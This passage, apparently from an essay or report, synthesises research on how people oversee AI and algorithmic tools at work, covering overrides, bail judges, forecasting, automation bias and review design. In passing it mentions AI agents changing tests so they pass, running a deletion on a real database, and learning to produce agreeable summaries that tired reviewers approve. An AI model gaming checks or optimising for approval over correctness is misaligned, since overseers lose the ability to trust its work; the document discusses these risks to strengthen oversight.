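Even managers who notice an informal practice can misread it. A supply chain analyst interviewed by Lee, Lee and Mutlu was frustrated with colleagues who ignored the scheduling system, saying "it breaks everything for everyone else". He had a point, because if a warehouse team unloads the lorries in a different order from the schedule, the packers may have to wait for goods still on board. The unloading team may see only that its own order is faster.

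A crew member at a multinational chain said that an inspector came to check whether staff were following the AI's schedule. They would follow it for a while and then go back to their own arrangement, because "we don't really like it". He had also noticed that, of three people who started at 4:30 and finished at noon, one was always at the bar. He suspected that the system assigned stations by speed or skill, but couldn't find out. Nobody could tell from a count of broken schedules whether the crew had noticed an unfair pattern or just preferred their own arrangement.

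Managers who know some psychology may label this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform better than people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. The effect is real, but an override alone doesn't show that a worker has this aversion. The Allegheny worker who discounted a high score because the father was in jail had a reason that applied to that family. Someone who distrusts algorithms in general would probably also reject scores without such a reason.

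A manager who has learned to respect workarounds may also make the opposite mistake and treat every departure from the system as expertise. Experienced and well-informed Dutch intelligence officers, for example, followed a bad rule when they deleted a burglary prediction because there had been no burglaries the week before.

### Reasons to leave some work unseen

Workers hide some informal practices because managers would forbid them if they knew. Suppose an employee checks an AI summary of a customer's medical letter by pasting the letter into a second chatbot. The comparison might catch an error, but it also sends private information to another company. There is good reason to prohibit this, even if the rule makes checking harder, and the employee has a motive not to mention the habit.

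Other practices are sound, but exposing them could do harm. A US warehouse worker told Partnership on AI that software monitored her from the moment she clocked in, including when she fetched water or used the bathroom. Her employer commonly fired people who fell behind its targets. She and her colleagues responded by cutting corners, and some gave up safe lifting techniques to save time. A company that timed every check of an AI system could produce a similar result, because employees would have a reason to drop useful checks that the software doesn't count, such as a phone call, in favor of those it does.

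Whether managers notice these practices depends largely on how they use a tool's feedback. Call centre agents in India used software that monitored their conversations and suggested solutions or a calmer tone. When employers used its feedback for coaching, agents could put it in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense, but that context was often missing when employers used the feedback to evaluate performance. An agent who had rightly ignored bad advice could then look like one who had ignored good advice. Allegheny's workers felt a similar pressure when an internal team counted their overrides.

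Long before workplace AI, nurses in the United States faced a choice about how visible to make their work. In the late 1980s, researchers at the University of Iowa began a standard classification of nursing work so that hospitals could record and value tasks that had gone uncounted. Geoffrey Bowker, Stefan Timmermans and Susan Leigh Star studied the project in the 1990s and found that a detailed list made nurses' contribution easier to see, but also made nurses easier to monitor and left them less room for judgement. The nurses who developed the classification therefore had to decide how much detail to leave out.

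Those nurses could at least shape how their own profession was described. According to AcaWiki's *Making Work Visible*, Suchman considered this a form of power and noted that making hidden service work visible can raise questions about how an organisation recognises and rewards it. An employee who spends an hour a day correcting AI drafts might welcome those questions if they could lead to more time or pay. But if they are likely to lead to a target for corrections per hour, the employee has good reason to say that the tool works fine.

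## When informal checks improve results and when they fail

Allegheny County's internal team counted how often workers overrode the screening tool, and any employer whose software keeps a log can do the same. The count doesn't show whether the overrides helped. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations and a worker overrides 100 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one:

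net change in correct decisions = right overrides − wrong overrides.

A worker who is right in 60 of 100 overrides adds 20 correct decisions, while one who is right in 40 loses 20, even though their override rates are identical. A colleague who overrides only ten recommendations and is right in nine of them adds eight, so the most accurate worker doesn't always help the most.

The sum counts all mistakes equally, even though some are often worse than others. A doctor who orders nine needless follow-up scans to find one cancer scores minus eight, yet many patients would accept the extra scans to have the cancer found. Calculating the sum also requires finding out whether the worker or the software was right. If a bank employee refuses a loan that the software approved, nobody learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

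### Judges and a risk score

Bail decisions raise the same problem, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around it using cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. They receive a report with a points-based score for each risk and a recommendation to release or detain. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations in 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

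Some judges override the algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers, and this difference doesn't measure their skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released everyone below that score.

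On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The good and bad judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They also had similar years of experience, though the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with three years of data, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones deserved more discretion.

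Outside pressure can also change the override rate without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to following the recommendations about as often as before.

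### Hiring, stocking shelves and forecasting sales

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found in *Discretion in Hiring* that frequent overrides by hiring managers were associated with worse results. They studied 15 companies that filled simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Turnover was a constant problem, and the median worker stayed only 99 days. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

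The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed about 6% less time, even compared with those of managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

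The data didn't include job offers, so some exceptions may be cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones said no. But the companies sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month, which allowed a direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired first was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

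A randomised experiment at a car parts retailer avoids the problem of unseen differences between managers. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha compared stores that followed a data-driven tool's decisions about which parts to stock with stores where merchants could override them. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to use, while a merchant may know who will want it.

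Sales forecasters can partly overrule a program by adjusting its forecast. If the program predicts sales of 600 units, a forecaster who expects a successful promotion might raise the figure to 650. If the shop then sells 580, the adjustment was in the wrong direction. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted 75% of forecasts on average.

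At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some people tweaked figures mainly to show they were doing their job. Downward adjustments worked much better than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, apparently out of optimism. Without the upward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

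At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments seemed to double the error, from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty, which is deliberately higher than likely sales. Anyone who scores overrides needs to know what the person making them was trying to achieve.

Newer data are similarly mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only slightly more than half of products.

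### Private information and feedback

Economists call information that a person has and the system lacks "private information". The Allegheny workers used it when they discounted a high score because the father was in jail, as did the merchants who knew something about a new product. In forecasting, the large adjustments probably worked because people are only willing to make them when they have reliable information, such as news of a promotion that isn't in the program's data.

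Private information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts available to both the judge and the original algorithm. The good judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever else they took into account was useful. The weaker judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that they were adding noise.

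In a survey, the good judges said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. These comparisons are not conclusive, but they fit the point that an extra fact helps only if it predicts the outcome.

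People can learn which facts do so if they find out how their decisions turned out. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to notice that those they hired as exceptions left early. Bail judges get lopsided feedback. A released defendant who commits a crime may come back to court, but a judge can't tell whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Overrides that detain someone therefore almost never look like mistakes, and a judge could make them for years without learning anything from them.

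Forecasters are in a much better position because they see actual sales every month. Yet none of the four companies kept a useful record of why staff had changed a forecast, although 69% of companies in a separate survey said they recorded reasons. Without that record, people can easily find an explanation for every random swing in sales. Fildes and Goodwin heard one explanation for why customers had stocked up before a price rise, and another for why they hadn't the year before.

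The evidence that private information helps is stronger than the evidence that feedback does. None of these studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so they can't show how much feedback would have improved the judges' or managers' performance. Statistical correction may also help where training doesn't. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, a procedure that removed the usual bias from people's adjusted forecasts made those forecasts more accurate.

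### Overseers given biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight corrects discrimination, which is one of the main things European law expects of it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

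One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. With either AI, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI rated that person two points higher, but this was enough to change who got chosen. People deciding alone had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

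So people can overrule a biased system often and still pass on its bias. To cancel the bias, they would have had to overrule the system specifically in the cases where gender or nationality had changed its recommendation. Instead, their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

The payment scheme may have contributed to the result. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI than they did by using their own judgement, so correcting the generic AI's discrimination could cost them money. Real employers can create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of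 Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### People and AI together

Laboratory experiments allow a broader comparison because researchers can test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research group, covers 1,955 results, of which 171 also include the AI working alone. The table gives average differences in standard deviations.

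| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two rows are compatible. If a person gets 70% of answers right, an AI gets 90% and the pair gets 82%, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The larger loss in 2026 isn't good evidence that the loss is growing, since its margin of error runs from −0.52 to −0.18 and includes the earlier figure.

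Nearly all the variation in the 2026 results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so some combinations do much better than the −0.35 average and some much worse. Laboratory participants also seldom know anything about a case that the AI doesn't, so they lack the main advantage that the better judges and merchants had. The results are a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will improve a system, but they are weak evidence about reviewers who know more about the case, such as a nurse who knows the patient.

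### How good practice decays

A check that works at first can stop working even if no one decides to drop it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one reason in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for failures the designers can't foresee. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and failures become rarer as a system becomes more reliable.

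Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who carried out several tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. The failures were therefore easy to see, but volunteers with several tasks had moved their attention to those that seemed to need it more. Reviewing this research in 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A law that asks overseers to remain aware of automation bias may therefore not prevent it either.

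Checking less as a system proves reliable is partly sensible, but it becomes a bias when people relax more than its track record justifies, or before it has one. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly researchers and students, try an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. The system paused at three points until the user approved its work. Even with these mandatory approvals, 35% said after about 15 minutes of use that they had high trust in its summaries without further checking. Those who expected it to save more time tended to trust it more. The survey didn't record how carefully participants had checked the system's work.

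The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of decay in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time, the shuttle had come back safely and the engineers had reasons to classify the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed procedure while their idea of normal changed.

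The same thing could happen to a developer who skips a review before a deadline and finds that nothing breaks. Suppose the shortcut leads to a serious failure once in every 100 uses. The chance of using it 50 times without trouble is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61, or 61%.

The developer should therefore expect fifty uneventful uses even from a shortcut that will probably cause serious trouble within the next hundred or so. Some people told Salerno and colleagues that they had come to pay less attention to permission requests. This could be normalisation, boredom or well-founded trust, and researchers would have to follow the same people for months to tell which.

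The third way is loss of skill. The best-known evidence comes from a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, which *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published in August 2025. Four centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

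Critics questioned whether lost skill was the cause. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed during those months could explain the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to the workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 when examinations with AI are included. Tired or hurried doctors find less. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it, although trials of such systems usually find an increase. That makes it more likely that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

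Three months also seems short for doctors with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each to lose their skill. They may have kept it but got used to searching less hard, which would be easier to reverse. The drop is big enough to take seriously, particularly for trainees who have no earlier skill to rely on, but the study doesn't show how much of it the AI caused.

### Better models and rarer errors

Most of the tools in the field studies were simple: the bail algorithm added up points, and the forecasting programs extended past sales. Overriding a more accurate system is riskier, even if the worker's judgement stays the same. For example, a worker who reviews 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones would correct fewer errors and introduce more if the system were more accurate.

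| | Tool wrong in 20% of cases | Tool wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions by the tool alone | 800 | 950 |
| Mistakes the worker corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Mistakes the worker creates | 80 | 95 |
| Correct decisions after overrides | 840 | 885 |

The worker improved on the old tool by 40 decisions and makes the new one worse by 65, without having become any less perceptive. There are now so few wrong recommendations that false alarms outnumber real catches. In general, overrides help only if

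share of wrong recommendations overridden ÷ share of right ones overridden > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*,

where *e* is the tool's error rate. For a tool that is wrong in 20% of cases, the worker must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 5% the figure is 19 times, and at 1% it is 99 times. The worker in the table manages six.

The best argument that better models make informal checks less necessary is that checkers will find fewer mistakes per hour, and a person who trusts a hunch over the system will usually be wrong. An organisation might do better to spend that time on something else.

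The opposing argument is that the mistakes stronger models still make are harder to find. A quick look can catch a weak model's omitted column or invented web page. Stronger models make fewer of these errors, so a larger share of their mistakes are plausible misreadings in otherwise excellent work. People also get less practice at the task. The World Economic Forum article argues that this is why oversight risk rises with capability.

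Errors that are harder to catch don't by themselves make the overall result worse. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10% of 1,000 documents and an employee catches 80 of the 100, so 20 get through. If a better model makes mistakes in only 1% and the employee catches just three of the ten, seven get through. But companies tend to use a better model for more work. If the employee's team now produces 10,000 documents, the model makes mistakes in 100 of them, and 70 get through at the same catch rate. The company then sends out more than three times as many faulty documents as it did with the old model, even though each customer is less likely to receive one. If the company also gives the model more important work, each error may do more damage.

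Both arguments can therefore hold in the same office, and they apply to different habits. The arithmetic of overrides is an argument against replacing the system's answer with one's own. It is a much weaker argument against checking further when in doubt, as the lung radiologists did when they scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a false alarm then wastes a few minutes instead of causing a wrong decision. Skimming for obvious errors becomes less useful as those errors disappear, but a phone call to the warehouse still provides a fact that even an excellent model may not have.

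### When a heuristic deserves trust

A heuristic is worth using in place of a full check if

time saved per item > error rate × drop in detection × cost of a missed error.

Suppose a full check of a report takes ten minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a quick check takes one minute and catches 60%. If 2% of reports contain an error, the quick check misses an extra 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 errors per report. It saves nine minutes per report, so it saves time overall if each missed error creates less than 9 ÷ 0.006 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, of extra work. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo creates far less work than that. But nobody should weigh the harm from a wrong dose in a patient's discharge letter against minutes saved, so such a letter needs the full check.

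The rule depends on accurate numbers, but most people guess how much detection drops. They can measure the drop by planting known errors in the work, including the kind they fear most, as the operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study did when she recreated old faults to see whether her tests caught them. A small trial doesn't prove much, because a quick check that catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing about one in ten errors overall. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than the ones a model makes.

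A heuristic deserves more trust if it brings in outside evidence, as O'Brien and colleagues argue for checks in general. It also needs feedback on the work people accept as well as the work they reject. An employee who fully checks a few randomly chosen items each week, including ones that looked fine, will eventually see what the quick check misses, whereas investigating only suspicious items will mostly confirm that they are worth investigating.

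Mistakes should be easy to undo, since even a well-tested quick check misses some. A developer can reasonably skim changes to a prototype with several saved versions, but not a command that deletes the only copy of a database. Trust in a quick check should also end when the company switches to a new model, because the rate and kind of errors change, and earlier measurements of how much the check catches apply only to the old model.

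## Building oversight from observed practice

A company that wants to keep its employees' useful checks and replace the weak ones first has to find out how employees check AI output. Researchers learn more by asking about particular cases and watching people work than by asking "Do you review AI output carefully?", because most people will say yes to that question.

### Finding out what people do

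The written procedure is a good place to start. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing one, covering who does the task, who oversees it, what authority and technology each person has, and how overseers notice risks and act on them. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that each of two official overseers would leave problems to the other.

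The template was designed for planning and assessing oversight, so the answers can easily describe work as imagined. A researcher could fill in a second copy after watching the work, then compare the two. At the furniture shop, the first copy would show Amina reviewing refunds in the refund window. The second would also include the accounts program and the phone call from the warehouse.

Observation can also show how people's attitude to a check changes. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. A researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings without taking part and heard them mention the task less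 and less as the term went on, which a count of logged reviews would not have shown. The tutors said in a later workshop that they had been sharing conversations with one another through private channels, which the review software could not record.

Walking a person through a recent case can bring out what they noticed. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a version of this called the critical decision method while studying fire commanders. The interviewer asks for an account of one difficult incident, builds a timeline, and goes back over each decision to ask what the person saw and what would have changed their mind. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses caring for premature babies, and reported in 1993 that the nurses relied on some signs of infection that the medical literature did not list.

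When studying AI use, the interviewer should choose some of the cases from the log, because people tend to offer the ones that flatter them. These should include outputs the person accepted, since logs seldom record why. People may still tidy up their reasoning when they look back.

A diary suits checks that are too brief or scattered to observe. Whenever Amina looks outside the refund window, she could write down what made her look and whether what she found changed the refund. After two weeks, her notes might show that she phones the warehouse about sofas but never about lamps. Diaries have their own biases. People forget to write in them on busy days, when they may also check less, and keeping a diary may prompt extra checks.

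None of these methods shows whether a check catches errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated an agent's work, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for further evidence, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with any fault. Participants did six programming tasks while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Two tasks contained an obvious fault, two contained a silent one, and two had no fault.

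An employer can do something similar without eye tracking by planting faults in a practice session, asking people how sure they are, and watching what they open. Someone who searches hard but misses the fault needs different help from someone who never looked.

### Reviewing the plan and a few results

Many developers already judge an agent mainly by its plan, and products can support this by asking them to approve the plan before the work begins. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, the plan for the shops' order download might sensibly include deleting some test orders, but the agent might then run the deletion on the real database.

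Earlier research cited by Salerno and colleagues found that users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can spoil everything after it. In the order download example, the developer could check the query that selects the orders and then the first finished file. The developer would have two more results to inspect, but not dozens of separate edits.

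Better checkpoints won't necessarily make people better at correcting the problems they find. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

### Automatic checks and expert cues

Software can take over checks that need no judgement, such as whether the order file has the right columns and contains only one branch's orders. Developers use deny lists and tests in much the same way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi recommend such checks. They also suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so that reviewers can judge related actions as a whole.

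Automation can also remove the judgement it was meant to support. A reviewer who sees only the cases that software flags may forget what ordinary work looks like, and cannot catch what the software misses. The developer should therefore still see a random sample of the work that passed, and decide questions that cannot be settled by checking columns, such as whether branch managers need customers' phone numbers.

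Where people do have to judge, the display should show what an expert would look for. Examples include the fruit fly researcher's plot of alternating legs and the speed threshold for labelling a leg's movement. A trained classifier could have used more information, such as the fly's posture, but the researcher could see the threshold as a line on the graph and compare it with the movement.

Passi and Singh recommend this kind of selective display to companies that build agents. An expert doing high-stakes work may need a detailed record of each action, while a beginner may do better with alerts and a simple summary. They also want users to be able to click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and to have clear guidance on what each setting does.

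A better display can save time without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser, with 12 participants each. In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

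The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a specification summary. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

The final design spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the aquarium task, for example, it would help to see what the agent assumed about whether the two-year-old needs a ticket. Participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). A company that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the new display a success, though these estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants.

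### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants used suggestions from a simulated AI to choose which ingredients to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

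These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed many. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking got most of the benefit.

The results of a later test with AI plans were much less clear. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

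Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the researchers concluded that this question worked best. But these participants did significantly better only than those asked the "what if" question, not than those asked no question. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging the work correctly were less than half as high for participants asked about assumptions as for those asked no question. The two analyses gave opposite results, so the experiment doesn't justify adding the question to a product.

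Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, even though the people who answered it accepted faulty work most often. Users' opinions are therefore a poor way to choose between such designs.

The pauses that workers already use may be a better model. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's marks, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that software prompt users for such an opinion and record it. This suits a diagnosis that the person can make alone. Developers can't assess 500 lines of code before seeing them, but they can first write down what the finished file should contain.

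### Reasons that reach the developers

The statistics tutors' biggest complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer had held the feedback back to check its quality before students saw a changed assistant. In week 9, the researchers used the feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, telling it to keep its explanations short and reveal less in its hints. They also let tutors choose which conversations to review, save some for later, discuss them on a shared page, message students and receive comments on their own feedback.

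The tutors' sense of mastery then rose in seven of eight cases and stayed the same in the other. But all eight raised doubts about their impact at the final workshop. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between what overseers do and how the system behaves. They changed several things at once and did not measure whether the tutors caught more faults, so the study is better evidence about the experience of oversight than about its accuracy.

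The same link matters when workers override a recommendation. If Amina writes "delivery charge counted twice" instead of "wrong amount", a developer knows what to search for in other refunds, and can fix the fault and tell her. The software should also ask for a reason for some approvals, so that disagreeing isn't the only choice that takes extra effort.

Developers also need to know what standard the reviewers are using. One tutor said they had considered a behaviour a problem in one chat and its opposite a problem in another. If the tutors can't agree on how much help the assistant should give, some of their feedback will push it to help more and some to help less.

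### Improving "tests pass, so accept"

Accepting code when its tests pass saves a lot of reading, so the habit is worth keeping in part. Each control in this table addresses one of the habit's weaknesses.

| How passing tests can mislead | Added control |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads a requirement and puts the same mistake in the code and the test | The developer writes the expected result first, with a cancelled order showing a total of zero |
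| The agent changes a test so that it passes | Software blocks changes to the developer's tests |
| The tests cover too little | The developer breaks the code on purpose and checks that a test fails |
| Nobody has thought of the danger | A person reads all risky changes and a random sample of the rest |

For the third control, the developer could remove the line that limits managers to their own branch. If every test still passes, no test protects customers at the other branches. Programmers call this mutation testing when software makes the changes automatically.

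Suppose the developer receives 20 changes a week. Reading one takes 30 minutes, and looking at its test results takes two. Reading everything would take ten hours, while relying on tests alone takes 40 minutes. Under the new rule, the developer also spends five minutes per change writing expected results, reads the four changes that affect customer data, payments or deletion, and reads two of the other 16 at random:

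40 + (20 × 5) + (6 × 30) = 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes.

That is eight times as long as looking at test results, but a little over half as long as reading everything. Planting faults in the code takes extra time, though a team might do it once a month. If the tests have repeatedly caught these faults, the team could read fewer ordinary changes until it switches to a new model.

The delivery note that begins with an equals sign could still get past a developer who doesn't know the trick, so a colleague who knows about security should read some of the risky changes. When a fault escapes, the team adds a test so the same fault can't return unnoticed. To find out whether the whole rule works, the team would have to compare the faults that escape before and after adopting it.

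### Time, authority and shared responsibility

These controls need time that managers may not have planned for. Passi and Singh advise organisations to treat oversight as part of the job, with its own hours, training and staff, rather than as an addition to a full workload. The African data annotators in Partnership on AI's research had such an arrangement. Their employer asked them to test new annotation software and freed them from the strict targets set for colleagues with client deadlines. They could still earn bonuses for speed and accuracy while reporting faults.

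Overseers also need the authority to overrule the AI. Some Indian call centres let workers treat the AI's advice as a suggestion, while others expected them to follow it except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Both groups remembered advice they thought was wrong, but the workers who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the service they gave. Passi and Singh want organisations to name in advance who can stop an AI agent, withdraw its passwords, order a new run or challenge a result before anyone relies on it.

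One person can't do all of this. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. At the furniture shop, Amina would correct the refund in front of her, a developer would look for the double delivery charge across all refunds, and a compliance officer would check that customers had received what the law entitles them to. Amina can both use the tool and oversee it, but she needs a way to alert the developer when she finds a fault she can't fix.

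Incident reporting can support oversight if people can use it without getting into trouble. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent, and decide what counts as an incident. Their definition includes results the agent reached by an unsound method, such as the fruit fly average based on one fly, even if the number is right.

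Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A company could offer similar protection to employees who report approving a bad AI output.

### Keeping overseers capable

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI agents wears down the skill and attention that supervision requires. They describe a possible feedback loop in which a company treats reviewers' approvals as evidence of success and uses them to train the next version of the agent. Tired reviewers approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, so the agent learns to produce more of them, which makes careful review less likely.

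Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. The lawyer in the World Economic Forum article, for example, could draft one contract in ten without it. They also recommend choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval and dropping output targets that penalize careful checking. Many of these measures would help even when reviewers are too tired to notice that their judgement has worsened.

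Some of the remedies conflict. Rotation gives people a rest but moves them away from the cases they know best. The paper lists proposals and doesn't test them together. Its agreement with the developer interviews and the Data & Society primer adds little support, since Passi co-wrote all three.

The three authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work continues. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but note that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on users' ratings can reward agreeable answers over correct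 ones.

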